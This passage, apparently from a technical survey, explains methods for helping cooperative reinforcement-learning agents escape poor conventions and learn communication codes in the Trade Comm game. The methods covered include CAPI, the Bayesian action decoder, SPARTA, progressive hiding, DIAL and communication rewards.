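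The same method worked much better on another common-payoff task. One player controlled the front leg of a simulated cheetah and the other the rear leg, and both earned a reward for running fast. Early in training, the rear-leg player learned to lift the unskilled front leg out of the way. Later policies used both legs. After 16 rounds, the average return was higher than that of agents trained by self-play, and it varied less between runs. In Trade Comm, a clear message earns nothing until the partner acts on it. In the cheetah task, one player can often improve the return alone, because a rear leg that runs well is useful even if the front leg does nothing.

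### A comparison with ten items

*Combining Tree-Search, Generative Models, and Nash Bargaining Concepts in Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning* compares 16 meta-solvers on 12 games as part of a study of negotiation. One of the games is a much larger version of Trade Comm, with ten items and ten words. The experiments include exact best responses and ones learned with DQN. The paper plots the Trade Comm results but does not explain them, and discusses only other games in detail.

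Its general findings suggest that the 2021 ranking may not carry over to larger games. In the experiments with exact best responses, CE and CCE solvers sometimes became unstable or failed when the meta-game grew large. On a small cooperative version of bridge, projected replicator dynamics was among the methods that came closest to the optimum, although it had made no progress on three-item Trade Comm.

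The paper also introduces meta-solvers based on the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the players' gains over what they would get without an agreement. This can lead to fairer deals when players want different things. In Trade Comm, the payoff is common, so both players gain the same amount and maximising the product also maximises the payoff. These solvers therefore have the same objective there as a maximum-welfare solver.

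The study's welfare measure can hide the benefit of a joint distribution because it averages each player's policies separately and then pairs the two averages. If the distribution is an even mixture of "both use code A" and "both use code B", each player's average policy uses each code half the time. Together the averages earn 1/2, although both pairs in the mixture earn 1. A joint meta-solver's pool may therefore still have contained an optimal pair even if its welfare score in this study was low. The 2021 experiments avoided this problem by scoring the joint distribution itself, and also the highest-welfare equilibrium that the pool could support.

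### Correlated equilibria without a population

Lee, Lelli and colleagues (2026), in *Phi-Actor-Critic*, pursue high-paying correlated equilibria without keeping a pool of policies. Each agent has a single policy, and a shared critic estimates its *swap regret*, which is how much more it would have earned by replacing one action with another. For an action a′ that the agent did not take, this is

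max(0, Q(a′, others' actions) − Q(action taken, others' actions)),

where Q is the expected return. If all agents keep their average swap regret low in a repeated game, their overall pattern of play comes close to a CE. Since that could still be a poor one, the method maximises the agents' total return while penalising any agent's regret above a set limit. At the start of training it suspends the penalty and encourages exploration, because agents can't regret actions whose results they have never seen.

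Lee and colleagues tested the method on three matrix games, several simulated tasks with moving agents, and a game about harvesting a shared resource, but not on Trade Comm. In the cooperative task, agents had to cover a set of landmarks without colliding. The actor-critic method COMA had by far the lowest regret, at 44, but the worst average reward, at −91, because its agents had settled on a poor way of working together. The new method had a regret of 460 and the best reward, at −42.

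A silent convention in Trade Comm would raise the same difficulty. Whenever a trade fails, both requests are wrong, so neither player could have saved it by changing a single action. Swap regret is therefore zero, and the penalty gives the players no reason to leave the convention. They would have to discover a better code during early exploration, before the convention takes hold.

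## Planning from what both players publicly know

Two players with a silent convention could escape it by changing their policies together. Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis (2012), in *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing*, showed how a team can plan such changes as if it were a single decision-maker. *Solving Common-Payoff Games with Approximate Policy Iteration* turned this idea into a learning method, cooperative approximate policy iteration (CAPI), which usually solves Trade Comm with twelve items.

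### An imagined coordinator

An imaginary coordinator sees everything that is public and nothing that is private. In Trade Comm, it hears both words but never sees an item. The right word for player 1 depends on player 1's item, so the coordinator issues a *prescription*, an instruction that covers every item player 1 might hold, such as "send red if you have the apple and green if you have the book". Player 1 then looks at its item and follows the prescription.

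The coordinator also keeps a *public belief*, the probability of each possible deal given the words so far and the prescriptions behind them. When it hears a word, it updates the probability of each item player 1 might hold:

new probability ∝ old probability × [the prescription gives this word for this item]

The bracket equals 1 if the statement is true and 0 if not, and the coordinator then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. After the prescription above, "red" means that player 1 certainly has the apple. If the prescription had been "send red whatever you have", the same word would have left the belief unchanged. A word's meaning therefore depends partly on what player 1 would have sent with a different item.

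Each player can run an identical copy of the coordinator's program during the game, so they don't need a separate coordinator. Both copies receive the same public words and therefore issue the same prescriptions. Player 2 knows player 1's code from the start because its own copy chose the same code.

Nayyar and colleagues proved that a team loses nothing by planning from what both players publicly know. Every joint policy has an equivalent coordinator strategy with the same expected payoff, and vice versa. Finding the best joint policy is therefore the same as finding the coordinator's best strategy, a problem for one decision-maker with a partial view. Standard methods for such problems work backwards from the last decision, and they don't stop at a joint policy merely because neither player can improve it alone.

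Planning from public information can also shorten the search. In an example by Nayyar and colleagues, two controllers both see one public bit, and each also sees a private bit and chooses between two actions. Each controller has 16 possible strategies, which makes 256 pairs. Once a coordinator has seen the public bit, it only has to give each controller a prescription, which is a rule for turning the private bit into an action. Each controller has four possible prescriptions, so the coordinator compares 16 pairs for each value of the public bit, or 32 in total.

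### Two items, worked backwards

The coordinator can solve the two-item, two-word version of Trade Comm by starting from the requests. If both items are certain under the public belief, it can prescribe the correct swap, for a payoff of 1. If either item is uncertain, its expected payoff is at most 1/2.

Player 2 then sends a word. If player 1's item is already public, the coordinator should have player 2 use a different word for each item, because both items will then be public and the trade will succeed. If player 1's item is still uncertain, no word from player 2 can raise the expected payoff above 1/2.

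The coordinator can now value the four possible prescriptions for the first word.

| Player 1's word for the apple | Player 1's word for the book | What the word reveals | Payoff if the rest goes as well as possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| red | red | Nothing | 1/2 |
| green | green | Nothing | 1/2 |
| red | green | Player 1's item | 1 |
| green | red | Player 1's item | 1 |

An independent learner evaluates a word by how its partner responds now, while the coordinator evaluates it by the best response it could prescribe later. Leaving a silent convention takes four changes, three of which bring no reward on their own. The coordinator can evaluate all four together as one plan with a value of 1.

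The two codes in the last rows are equally good, so both copies of the program must break the tie the same way. The designer can ensure this with a rule such as choosing the first code on a list.

This calculation takes 2,320 comparisons, whereas the game has 4,194,304 joint policies. A prescription can leave one of three public beliefs about a player's item: that it is certainly the apple, certainly the book, or equally likely to be either. The coordinator compares 4 prescriptions for the first word, 4 for the second word under each of these beliefs, and 256 pairs of request prescriptions under each of the nine combinations of beliefs.

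### Six small games

Sokota and colleagues tested the approach on the Tiny Hanabi Suite by running ordinary Q-learning on the coordinator's problem. It solved all six games, while the best standard learner solved four.

Game C shows why. Player 1 has two cards and two actions, so the coordinator has four prescriptions to choose from at the start. If player 2 responds as well as possible, these prescriptions are worth 2.5, 2.25, 2 and 1.75. The coordinator compares 2.5 directly with the 2.25 where independent learners can get stuck.

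Sokota's thesis also tested coordinators that use less public information. One used only the current step of the game, and the other used no public information and chose a complete joint policy at once. Both solved all six games with their best settings. With median-quality settings, the first solved four and the second solved five, while the coordinator that used all public information still solved six. The thesis attributes the difference to too little training rather than to poor equilibria.

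### The number of prescriptions

This planning is difficult because the number of prescriptions grows exponentially with the number of items. With twelve items and twelve words, player 1 has 12^12 possible prescriptions for the first word, or about 9 trillion. Player 2 has as many after each word it might hear. When the players make their requests, each has 144 options for each of twelve possible items, so there are 144^24 pairs of prescriptions, or about 6 × 10^51.

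Converting the game into a single coordinator's problem doesn't get around the hardness result for decentralized control. Garrido-Merchán lists single-agent planning with a partial view as PSPACE-complete, which researchers believe is easier than NEXP-complete. But the coordinator's problem can be exponentially larger than the original game, which cancels the advantage in the worst case.

Before CAPI, researchers had mostly used exact planning methods of this kind on games with at most hundreds of states and fewer than ten actions. A program for a larger game has to find good prescriptions without examining most of them.

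### How CAPI chooses a prescription

CAPI uses neural networks or tables to learn a policy, which gives probabilities for prescriptions, and a value function, which estimates how much the players will earn from a given public belief. At each decision, it does the following:

1. It takes the current public belief as input.
2. It draws a large number of prescriptions from its policy, 10,000 in the experiments.
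3. It scores each one by adding the expected immediate reward to the expected value of the next public belief.
4. It trains the policy towards the prescription with the highest score, and the value function towards that score.
5. It carries out the best prescription, or sometimes a random one from the sample in order to explore.

For player 1's first word, the score in step 3 is

score of a prescription = Σ over words (probability of the word × estimated value of the belief after it),

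because a word earns no immediate reward. CAPI calculates the probabilities and the next beliefs exactly from the rules. Only the values are estimates.

Two shortcuts keep the networks small. CAPI describes the public belief with a list for each player, showing which items are still compatible with the words so far. With twelve items, that takes 24 zeros and ones instead of a probability for each of 144 deals, and no information is lost. (DeepStack, a poker program, used the same compression.)

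The other shortcut is to have the policy choose the word for each item independently. It then needs only 12 probabilities for each of 12 items, or 144 numbers instead of 9 trillion. But the policy can't link its choices. With two items, it can't favour both one-to-one codes equally while avoiding the useless prescriptions, because picking each word at random gives both items the same word half the time. A method that improved this policy only in small steps could get stuck. CAPI can escape because it scores complete prescriptions and then trains the policy towards the best one.

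In Trade Comm, a sample of only 10,000 of the 9 trillion prescriptions is likely to include good codes. If an untrained policy chooses words uniformly at random, about one prescription in 18,600 uses a different word for every item, so the sample has a 42% chance of containing at least one perfect code. It also contains about 35 codes that use eleven of the twelve words.

The requests are also manageable, because once both items are public, only one entry in each player's prescription matters. A random pair of requests is correct one time in 20,736, so a sample of 10,000 contains a correct pair about 38% of the time. CAPI calculates the reward exactly, so it identifies a correct pair as soon as one is sampled. The value function can then learn which beliefs lead to successful trades before it is used to evaluate words.

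### Results on Trade Comm and their cost

CAPI solved Trade Comm with twelve items in 30 of 32 runs of 2,000 episodes each, and came close in the other two. None of the standard learners solved the game, even with up to 100 million episodes. Because there were only 32 runs, CAPI's true success rate could be anywhere from about 79% to 99%.

In Sokota's thesis, CAPI solved the fifteen-item game in 25 of 32 runs and nearly solved it in the other seven. It again drew 10,000 prescriptions, although a random sample of that size has only about a 3% chance of containing a perfect code for fifteen items. This may explain the lower success rate, but a difference of five runs could also be due to chance.

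CAPI needed 50,000 times fewer episodes than the standard learners, but each of its episodes covers much more experience. A Q-learner's episode is one round with one pair of items, while CAPI's plays out every public branch that has a positive probability. With a perfect code for twelve items, this means one decision before the first word, 12 before the second and 144 before the requests.

That makes 157 public situations with 10,000 prescriptions each, or about 1.6 million scored prescriptions per episode and 3.1 billion over 2,000 episodes. This assumes CAPI chooses both requests in one decision, and early episodes involve less work because poor codes use fewer words. A Q-learning pair makes four decisions per round, or 400 million in 100 million rounds. By this count, CAPI scored about eight times as many prescriptions as the Q-learners made decisions, and scoring a prescription takes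 more work than updating one table entry.

Comparing running times would be fairer, but Sokota and colleagues ran the standard learners for 24 hours and give only an episode count for CAPI. The experiment shows that CAPI can find solutions the others missed, but not that it needs less computation to do so.

### Abstracted Tiny Bridge

The other large test used Abstracted Tiny Bridge, a small cooperative version of contract bridge. Each of two players privately receives one of 12 hands. They then take turns bidding to decide the contract. Both players receive the same payoff, which depends on the contract, the hand of the player who chose it and their partner's hand.

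Players also use their bids to describe their hands. But each bid leaves fewer bids available later, so a player who uses many of them to describe a hand may no longer be able to reach the best contract. In Trade Comm, by contrast, sending a word never rules out a trade.

The game has over 50,000 states before the end of play, compared with 256 for Mars Rover, the largest game in many earlier papers on exact planning. CAPI solved it in 18 of 32 runs of 100,000 episodes each, while the standard learners didn't solve it in any run of 10 million episodes.

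CAPI's advantage was smaller here than on Trade Comm. Three of its runs did worse than many runs of the comparison learners, which the thesis attributes to the difficulty of learning the values of public beliefs in this game. Most of the possible score is also available without signalling. The best known policy that needs no coordination earns 20.32, and the thesis plots all its results on an axis from 20.2 to 21.0.

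CAPI also needed different settings. It kept a separate table of probabilities for each sequence of bids and considered the 10,000 most likely prescriptions instead of a random sample. During training, it sometimes chose completely at random for one hand.

### The Bayesian action decoder

*Bayesian Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Song and colleagues, 2018) had earlier applied the coordinator idea to a much larger game by using approximate beliefs instead of exact ones. It trained agents for the full two-player version of Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see their partner's cards but not their own. They use a limited number of hints to help each other play cards in the right order, and the highest score is 25. The players can start with about 6.2 × 10^13 combinations of hands, too many to give each its own probability.

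The Bayesian action decoder (BAD) instead keeps separate probabilities for each card and treats the cards as nearly independent. To infer what an action reveals, it samples possible hands and keeps those for which the prescription gives that action. Foerster and colleagues used 3,000 sampled hands per update in training and 20,000 in the final test. BAD also corrects for the fact that two players can't hold the same copy of a card.

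BAD chooses prescriptions much as CAPI's policy does, making an independent choice for each possible observation. But it draws only one prescription at a time and doesn't compare it with others. Both players use the same random seed, so they draw the same prescription.

Exploring requires random choices, but a partner can interpret a word only if its sender uses it consistently. This conflict may have hurt the actor-critic learners on Trade Comm. BAD resolves it by choosing at random between complete codes, each of which is consistent.

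BAD averaged 24.174 points over 100,000 games and got a perfect score in 58.6% of them. The agents learned, for example, to hint "red" or "yellow" when the partner's newest card was playable, and the partner played that card next in over 80% of cases. Similar agents without the Bayesian update averaged 23.919 points, so the update helped, but most of the score did not depend on it.

BAD isn't guaranteed to find an optimal policy, and Sokota and colleagues report that it can't solve game E of the Tiny Hanabi Suite, where a safe option yields 8 and using a code yields 10. Foerster and colleagues, who introduced the game as a test, used exact beliefs for it, so approximate beliefs can't explain the failure. The more likely cause is that BAD improves a factored policy in small steps.

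### SPARTA

*Improving Policies via Search in Cooperative Partially Observable Games* (Lerer, Hu and colleagues, 2019) introduced SPARTA, which starts with a working joint policy, the *blueprint*, and improves it during play. In the simpler version, only one player searches. It works out which hands it could hold given its partner's actions, simulates the rest of the game after each possible action, and chooses the action with the best average result. The simulations assume that both players follow the blueprint from then on.

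The players can't both do this independently, because each would interpret the other's actions by a blueprint that the other no longer follows. Lerer and colleagues found that such pairs performed poorly. In the version where both players search, each also repeats the partner's search for every hand the partner might have been looking at. There can be nearly ten million such hands, so the players agree on a limit in advance. If there are more hands than the limit, they delay the calculation until later actions rule out enough of them, and one player follows the blueprint in the meantime.

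Lerer and colleagues proved that searching can lower the expected score by at most

2 × T × Δ × A / √N,

where T is the length of the game, Δ the range of possible rewards, A the number of actions and N the number of simulations per decision. Four times as many simulations halve the bound. But this only compares the result with the blueprint, not with the best joint policy.

In two-player Hanabi, SPARTA raised the score of the simplified action decoder from 24.08 to 24.53 when one player searched and to 24.61 when both did. The share of perfect games rose from 56.1% to 75.5%. With a hand-written blueprint, a game took about 2 hours of processor time for one searching player and 90 hours for two.

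SPARTA would not help a pair with a silent convention in Trade Comm, because changing a single word or request can't improve on that convention. The search can make good use of an existing code, but it looks only one action ahead and can't plan a new code for both players.

| Method | Beliefs | Options it compares | Largest tests | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAPI | Exact | 10,000 prescriptions | Trade Comm, Abstracted Tiny Bridge | Hanabi is far too large for it |
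| BAD | Approximate, card by card | None; it draws one prescription | Two-player Hanabi | It misses the optimum even in a tiny game |
| SPARTA | Exact, but delayed when there are too many hands | Single actions, followed by the blueprint | Hanabi with two to five players | It may keep a poor blueprint |

A high score on Hanabi doesn't show that a method can solve Trade Comm. The simplified action decoder doesn't use public beliefs and never solved Trade Comm, yet it outscored BAD on Hanabi by 24.08 to 23.92 in Lerer and colleagues' comparison. (BAD's score is lower there than in its own paper because a stricter rule gives zero for games that end after three mistakes.)

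### Assumptions, and attempts to relax them

CAPI must be given the rules, including the probability of every deal and the reward for every outcome, whereas Q-learning needs neither. CAPI also needs exact public beliefs, which are easy to calculate for 144 deals but not for a full game of Hanabi.

Finally, one designer has to give both players the same program, and the players must agree on what is public. If the two copies of the program break a tie differently, or one misses a word, they may produce different prescriptions. Each player would then rely on a code that its partner isn't using.

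Some researchers have reduced the computation needed for search by relaxing the requirement for exact beliefs. *Learned Belief Search* (2021) replaces SPARTA's exact list of possible hands with a neural network that generates plausible ones. *Scalable Online Planning via Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning* (2021) trains the blueprint further during play instead of comparing every option. It notes that SPARTA would have to search about 20^20 joint policies to look two moves ahead, one for each player. *Is Vanilla Policy Gradient Overlooked?* lists a score of 24.62 for the fine-tuning method in two-player Hanabi, almost the same as SPARTA's 24.61. The method's advantage was larger in a harder version with fewer hints. Learned Belief Search and the fine-tuning method both still start from an existing policy.

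Sokota and colleagues hoped for a single method as reliable as CAPI on small games and as scalable as BAD. None seems to have appeared by late 2026. Recent work has instead relaxed individual assumptions, usually by accepting a weaker goal or studying a narrower class of games.

*Internal State-Based Policy Gradient Methods for Partially Observable Markov Potential Games* (2026) removes the need to know the rules. It notes that there are infinitely many possible public beliefs even when the number of states is finite, and that calculating them requires the full history and a model of the game. Its agents instead learn from their own observations using a limited memory. But they are trained to reach a Nash equilibrium, and a silent convention in Trade Comm is already one.

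*Nash Approximation Gap in Truncated Infinite-horizon Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) keeps public beliefs and prescriptions but assumes that the beliefs don't depend on the players' strategies. This assumption excludes Trade Comm, where the message "red" reveals an item only if player 1's strategy gives it a meaning.

*Principled Learning-to-Communicate with Quasi-Classical Information Structures* (2026) applies the public-information model to agents that learn to communicate. In a quasi-classical structure, if one agent's action affects what another observes, the second agent also knows what the first knew when it acted. Trade Comm doesn't have this structure either, since player 2 hears player 1's word without seeing player 1's item.

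*Towards Optimal Performance and Action Consistency Guarantees in Dec-POMDPs with Inconsistent Beliefs* (2025) drops the assumption that both players plan from the same belief. Its algorithm guarantees that two agents choose a consistent joint action even though they hold some data they have not shared. However, the agents exchange the data itself, so they don't have to agree on a code first.

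## Changing what agents see or are rewarded for in training

CAPI solves Trade Comm by planning for both players at once, which requires exact knowledge of the rules. Researchers have also tried to help ordinary learners by changing the conditions of training. They have shown agents information that is normally hidden, used one agent's errors to correct another's messages, and rewarded agents for communicating. The agents still have to play by the normal rules after training.

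### Practising with the cards face up

People often teach a card game by playing a few rounds with every hand visible. Heymann and Lanctot based a learning method, *progressive hiding*, on this idea. During training, a player may act on information that the rules would hide from it, but it pays a penalty for depending on that information. (A central critic also sees hidden information in training, but uses it only to judge actions.)

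Without the penalty, letting players see both items during training would not help in Trade Comm. They could trade perfectly without communicating, so they would have no reason to develop a code and would trade poorly once the items were hidden again.

Write μ for the policy a player uses in training and γ for its playable version, which depends only on what the player may know in a real game. Progressive hiding obtains γ from μ by averaging:

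γ(action | what the player may know) = average of μ(action | everything it sees in training).

The average covers all situations that would look the same to the player in a real game, weighted by how often each occurs. Suppose player 1 holds an apple and has heard "red", and player 2 is equally likely to hold an apple or a book. If under μ player 1 always asks for the item player 2 holds, then under γ player 1 asks for each item half the time.

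This step is a *projection*, meaning that applying it a second time changes nothing. A policy is playable exactly when it equals its own projection, so the distance between μ and γ measures how much a player relies on hidden information. The training objective is

expected payoff − λ × average squared distance between μ and γ,

where λ sets the size of the penalty. Playable policies pay no penalty, so the highest value of this objective is at least the payoff of the best playable policy.

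If λ is too small, players can do well in training with policies that perform poorly after averaging. A large λ keeps μ and γ close, but each update can move the policy only a little, and learning may get stuck at a local optimum.

### One round of the algorithm

Progressive hiding gives every decision in every training situation its own no-regret learner, and repeats these steps:

1. Each learner gives its current action probabilities. Together these make up μ.
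2. The algorithm averages μ to get the playable policy γ.
3. It calculates a score for every action in every situation.
4. Each learner receives the scores for its own actions and adjusts its probabilities.

After the last round, the algorithm returns γ, so its output is always playable. The score in step 3 is

expected payoff after the action − 2λ × [μ(action) − γ(action)] − expected penalties at later decisions.

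The middle term comes from the slope of the squared distance. Suppose player 1 can see that player 2 has a book and asks for it with probability 0.9, while the playable version asks for a book with probability 0.6. With λ = 0.5, the score for asking for the book drops by 2 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.3. If μ takes an action less often than γ does, that action gets a bonus instead.

### Why a forgetful team breaks regret minimisation

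Progressive hiding extends counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), which also places a separate learner at each information state. A learner's regret is how much better it would have done by always making the choice that was best in hindsight. In CFR, a player's overall regret can't exceed the sum of its learners' positive regrets, so keeping each learner's regret low keeps the player's regret low.

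When running CFR on Trade Comm, Heymann and Lanctot treat the team as a single player that makes four decisions, two words and two requests. If this player had no overall regret, it would earn as much as the best joint policy. Two players running CFR separately could both have zero regret in a silent convention, because neither can improve on it alone.

However, the CFR guarantee requires *perfect recall*, meaning that at each decision a player still knows everything it knew and did earlier. The team lacks perfect recall because it chooses the first word knowing player 1's item, then must choose the second word without that knowledge.

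The sum of the local regrets no longer limits the team's overall regret, as a silent convention with two items shows. If both players choose their words at random, changing a single word or request never raises the payoff, so every local regret is zero. But a full code would raise the payoff from 1/2 to 1, so the overall regret is 1/2.

Giving learners extra information during training can restore perfect recall. In this setup, the learner that chooses player 2's word sees both items and player 1's word. The learner that chooses player 1's request sees both items and both words, and the learner that chooses player 2's request also sees player 1's request. Heymann and Lanctot proved that the CFR bound then holds again.

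The bound applies to the altered game, including the penalty, so it doesn't guarantee a good playable policy. A second result limits how far μ can stay from γ by capping the average penalty at the overall regret plus twice the largest possible reward. With λ = 0.5 and rewards of at most 1, this allows an average squared distance of 4 even with zero regret. In two-item Trade Comm, players who always look at each other's items and use meaningless words have a distance of only 1, so the result doesn't rule out complete dependence on hidden information.

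### How the penalty can reward clear words

The penalised objective still seems well suited to Trade Comm. The table shows the objective's value for four joint policies in the game with two items and two words, at λ = 0.5. Under all but the first policy, the players look at both items during training and always make the right request.

| Policy in training | Payoff | Penalty | Objective | Payoff of the playable version |
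|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent convention | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Right requests, meaningless words | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Right requests, only player 1's word names its item | 1 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Right requests, both words name the items | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In the original game, a pair gains nothing when only one player starts to communicate clearly. In the modified game, the objective rises from 1/2 to 3/4 when only player 1 does so, because player 1's word reveals the hidden information that player 2's request depends on. Either player can therefore raise the objective by communicating clearly, even if the other does not.

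The players can also escape the silent convention. Suppose both hold apples, but the convention is to ask for books. The learner for player 2's request can see whether player 1 has asked for the apple, and earns 1 by doing the same if so. Asking for the apple then becomes worthwhile for player 1 too. This follows from the scoring rule, but Heymann and Lanctot did not trace how their agents learned.

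### Tests of progressive hiding

On Trade Comm, Heymann and Lanctot compared ordinary no-regret learning with two forms of progressive hiding. The first gave players the extra information that restores perfect recall. The second showed players both items but not the word they had sent, so it had no CFR guarantee. Over 100 runs with random starting policies, both forms reached the best payoff more often and faster than the baseline. Heymann and Lanctot plotted the average and the 10% quantile but did not report how many runs succeeded.

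The penalty was 0.5 in the game with two items and two words, and 3 in the larger game. It stayed constant throughout training, so these tests did not literally hide information progressively.

According to the text, the larger game has three items and two words. In that case, each player can at best split its items into a group of two and a single item, so the best possible payoff is 5/9, or about 0.56, compared with 1/3 for a silent convention. The plot's caption instead lists two items and three words, which would make the best possible payoff 1.

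These games are tiny. With two items and two words, the perfect-recall version needs 2 + 8 + 16 + 64 = 90 local learners. With twelve of each, it would need about three million, most of them choosing among 144 requests. A computer could store that many learners, but success on the small games doesn't show that so many would find a code.

Heymann and Lanctot also tested the method on *Cooperative Matching Pennies*, their game in which Bob learns to pass before Alice has learned to signal. The players earn 1 if Bob matches Alice's choice of heads or tails in the "same" state or picks the opposite in the "different" state. They lose 10 if he gets it wrong and get 0 if he passes, so he should pass unless he is more than 10/11 sure of the right answer. With a penalty of 0.05, progressive hiding had an expected payoff above 0.95 after 400 episodes in 48% of 1,000 runs, while plain CFR never did.

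This game is a weaker test of communication than it seems, because if Alice plays heads for "same" and tails for "different", heads is always the right answer for Bob and he doesn't need to interpret her choice. The main obstacle is the safe option of passing, which Trade Comm doesn't have.

On Abstracted Tiny Bridge, the best of Heymann and Lanctot's 50 runs scored 20.76 after 75 episodes, about two-thirds of the way from 20.32, the best known score without coordination, to CAPI's nearly 21. They stress how few episodes they used, but one round of their algorithm updates learners throughout the game, while a Q-learner's episode covers a single deal.

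They say the method's main limitation is that it is local, which they trace to their definition of regret. The theory also gives no rule for choosing λ or which hidden information to reveal. For λ, they suggest trying a range of constant values.

### Passing gradients through the messages

An older remedy changes the feedback a speaker receives. In Q-learning, player 1 learns about a word only from the reward that eventually follows it. *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Assael and colleagues, 2016) introduced differentiable inter-agent learning (DIAL), which connects the agents' neural networks during training so that the listener's errors directly adjust the speaker's messages.

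A gradient shows how a small change in a number would affect an error, so it can't pass through a choice between separate words. In training, DIAL therefore sends a real number m with added noise, squeezed into the range from 0 to 1:

message in training = logistic(m + noise).

In actual play, the message is 1 if m is positive and 0 otherwise. The noise hides small differences in m, which pushes the speaker towards two clearly separate values. Without noise, the values stayed near the middle.

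A small example in the paper's appendix shows why this helps. Agent 1 sees a random bit and sends a message. Agent 2 sees another random bit and picks one of two actions. The reward is 1 if the two bits and the number of the action add up to an even number, and −1 otherwise. Until the agents have a code, every message and every action earns 0 on average, so agent 1's Q-learning error is zero on average and it learns nothing. With DIAL, the average gradient for the speaker is

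E[(Q − r) × ∂Q/∂m × ∂m/∂θ],

where Q is the listener's estimate, r the reward and θ the speaker's parameters. The listener's error depends on agent 1's bit, so the gradient pushes the messages for 0 and 1 in opposite directions.

The middle factor, ∂Q/∂m, measures how much the listener's estimate changes with the message. An untrained network usually reacts a little to any input. But if the listener has learned to ignore messages completely, this factor is zero and the speaker again learns nothing.

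Foerster and colleagues compared DIAL with Q-learning on a riddle about prisoners who visit a room one at a time and can communicate only through a light switch. One of them must announce when all have visited. With three prisoners, every method found an optimal policy within 5,000 episodes. With four, DIAL did best when the agents shared one network, while Q-learners with separate networks did no better than agents that couldn't communicate.

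Another of their tests resembles Trade Comm more closely. Each of two agents sees an image of a digit from 0 to 9, sends four useful one-bit messages, and then guesses the other's digit. DIAL with a shared network learned an optimal code, while Q-learning failed. But the team received a reward of 0.5 for each correct guess, so a code that worked in only one direction earned half the maximum, whereas in Trade Comm such a code earns no more than a silent convention.

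Neither this work nor the reward scheme described below includes a test on Trade Comm, which appeared later. DIAL would probably help the players start using informative words. Even in a silent convention, player 2's trade succeeds only when player 1 holds the matching item, so knowing player 1's item would help player 2 predict its reward. DIAL's gradient reduces these prediction errors, so it could make words informative before they raise the payoff. But player 2 would still gain nothing by changing its request, because player 1 would keep asking for the conventional item.

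Later research developed variants of this idea. *A Survey of Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning with Communication* (2022) divides methods into those that learn messages from rewards and those that pass gradients between agents. One gradient-passing method lets agents send discrete messages even in training. It uses the channel's random noise to reconstruct a real-valued message from which it can calculate derivatives. *An Analysis of Discretization Methods for Communication Learning with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) used separate networks for messages and actions. This makes messages easier to learn when agents only need to share part of what they observe, as in Trade Comm, but may not work when they have to discuss a strategy. According to *Cheap Talk Discovery and Utilization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), DIAL's richer feedback reduces the experience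 agents need to find a code.

### Paying agents to speak clearly and to listen

DIAL needs access to both agents' networks. In *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues (2019) kept the learners independent and gave them extra rewards for communicating.

They point out that ignoring messages can be stable even when they carry a little information. If the listener has a single best action without communication, a weak hint won't change which action is best. A player in a silent convention is in this position because its partner will accept only one item.

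The speaker's extra reward uses entropy, a measure of how unpredictable something is:

signalling reward = λ × H(message overall) − [H(message given what the speaker has seen) − target]².

Here H is the entropy and λ is a weight, unrelated to the penalty in progressive hiding. The first term rewards using all words equally often. The second rewards keeping the randomness of the message, given the speaker's observation, close to a set target, typically about half the maximum. Eccles and colleagues had first tried to maximise the information in the messages directly, but this led to poor solutions. They suspect that learning got stuck because moving between two consistent codes requires passing through more random ones.

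Suppose there are two items and two words, λ is 1, the target entropy is half the maximum, and entropy is measured in bits. A speaker who always sends "red" gets a signalling reward of −0.25. A speaker who picks words at random gets 0.75, as does one who follows a one-to-one code perfectly. The highest reward, 1, goes to a speaker who follows such a code about 89% of the time. The signalling reward can therefore get a speaker to start using a code, but the game's own reward has to make the speaker follow it every time.

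The listener's extra reward is

listening reward = Σ over actions |π(action | with messages) − π(action | without messages)|,

where π is the listener's policy. A second network output estimates what the listener would do without messages. This reward is high whenever messages change the listener's behaviour, whether or not the change is useful.

Eccles and colleagues tested both rewards in two games, with 50 runs per setting. In the first, a speaker sees a digit and sends one of 20 messages, and a listener with its own digit must name the sum. The best score without communication is 0.1, and a run counted as good if it ended above 0.2. In the second, Treasure Hunt, one agent can see which of four tunnels holds treasure but can't reach it, while its partner can reach it but can't see it from a distance. A run counted as good if it scored above 13, the highest score in 50 runs without communication.

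| Extra reward | Good runs, digit sums | Good runs, Treasure Hunt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 28% |
| Listening | 88% | 64% |
| Signalling | 98% | 84% |
| Both | 100% | 94% |

The order of learning supports their explanation. They regularly measured how much each agent could gain by using the messages better. The listener's possible gain rose first with the signalling reward, and the speaker's rose first with the listening reward. Rewarding the speaker for influencing the listener, an idea from earlier research, didn't help. A speaker can influence a listener even when its messages don't depend on what the speaker has seen.

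The agents in Treasure Hunt still often settled on partial codes. In a typical successful run, the speaker reported only whether the treasure was in the rightmost tunnel and left its partner to search the others.

In Trade Comm, the timing of the signalling reward would probably matter. Suppose there are twelve items, and each player clearly names its own item and offers it, but guesses what to ask for. They earn 1/144 on average. If one player learns to ask for the item the other named, the average payoff rises to 1/12, and if both do, it rises to 1. But if the players have already settled on a convention that doesn't use messages, naming their items clearly doesn't by itself change their payoff.

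The listening reward could push both players out of the convention, but not towards the right requests. With two items, a player gets the same listening reward whether it reads its partner's code correctly or backwards. With twelve items, only one of about 479 million one-to-one readings is correct. Once the players left the convention, the payoff would have to guide them to the correct reading, and it can do so only when both happen to read some words correctly.

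Garrido-Merchán describes optimistic and lenient learning as ways to select an equilibrium rather than as improvements in learning. Rewards for communication can also select an equilibrium, but they change the game while they are in use. A designer who wants a perfect code may have to phase them out, because the signalling reward with its usual target is higher for a slightly random code than for a consistent one.

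## When two successful agents trained apart cannot trade

Suppose two separate runs of a training method on Trade Comm both end with a perfect code, so the players in each run score 1 together. If player 1 from one run plays with player 2 from the other, they will probably fail, just as players using codes A and B failed to trade the apple and the cup. Researchers measure this with *cross-play*, the score that agents from separate training runs get when they play together.

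A low cross-play score is a different problem from a poor equilibrium. Both runs have found a best joint policy, so more training would not raise either run's score, and neither score shows that anything is wrong. When an agent from one run is paired with an agent from the other, their policies are usually not in equilibrium, but neither agent can adapt because training has ended.

### What a mixed pair earns

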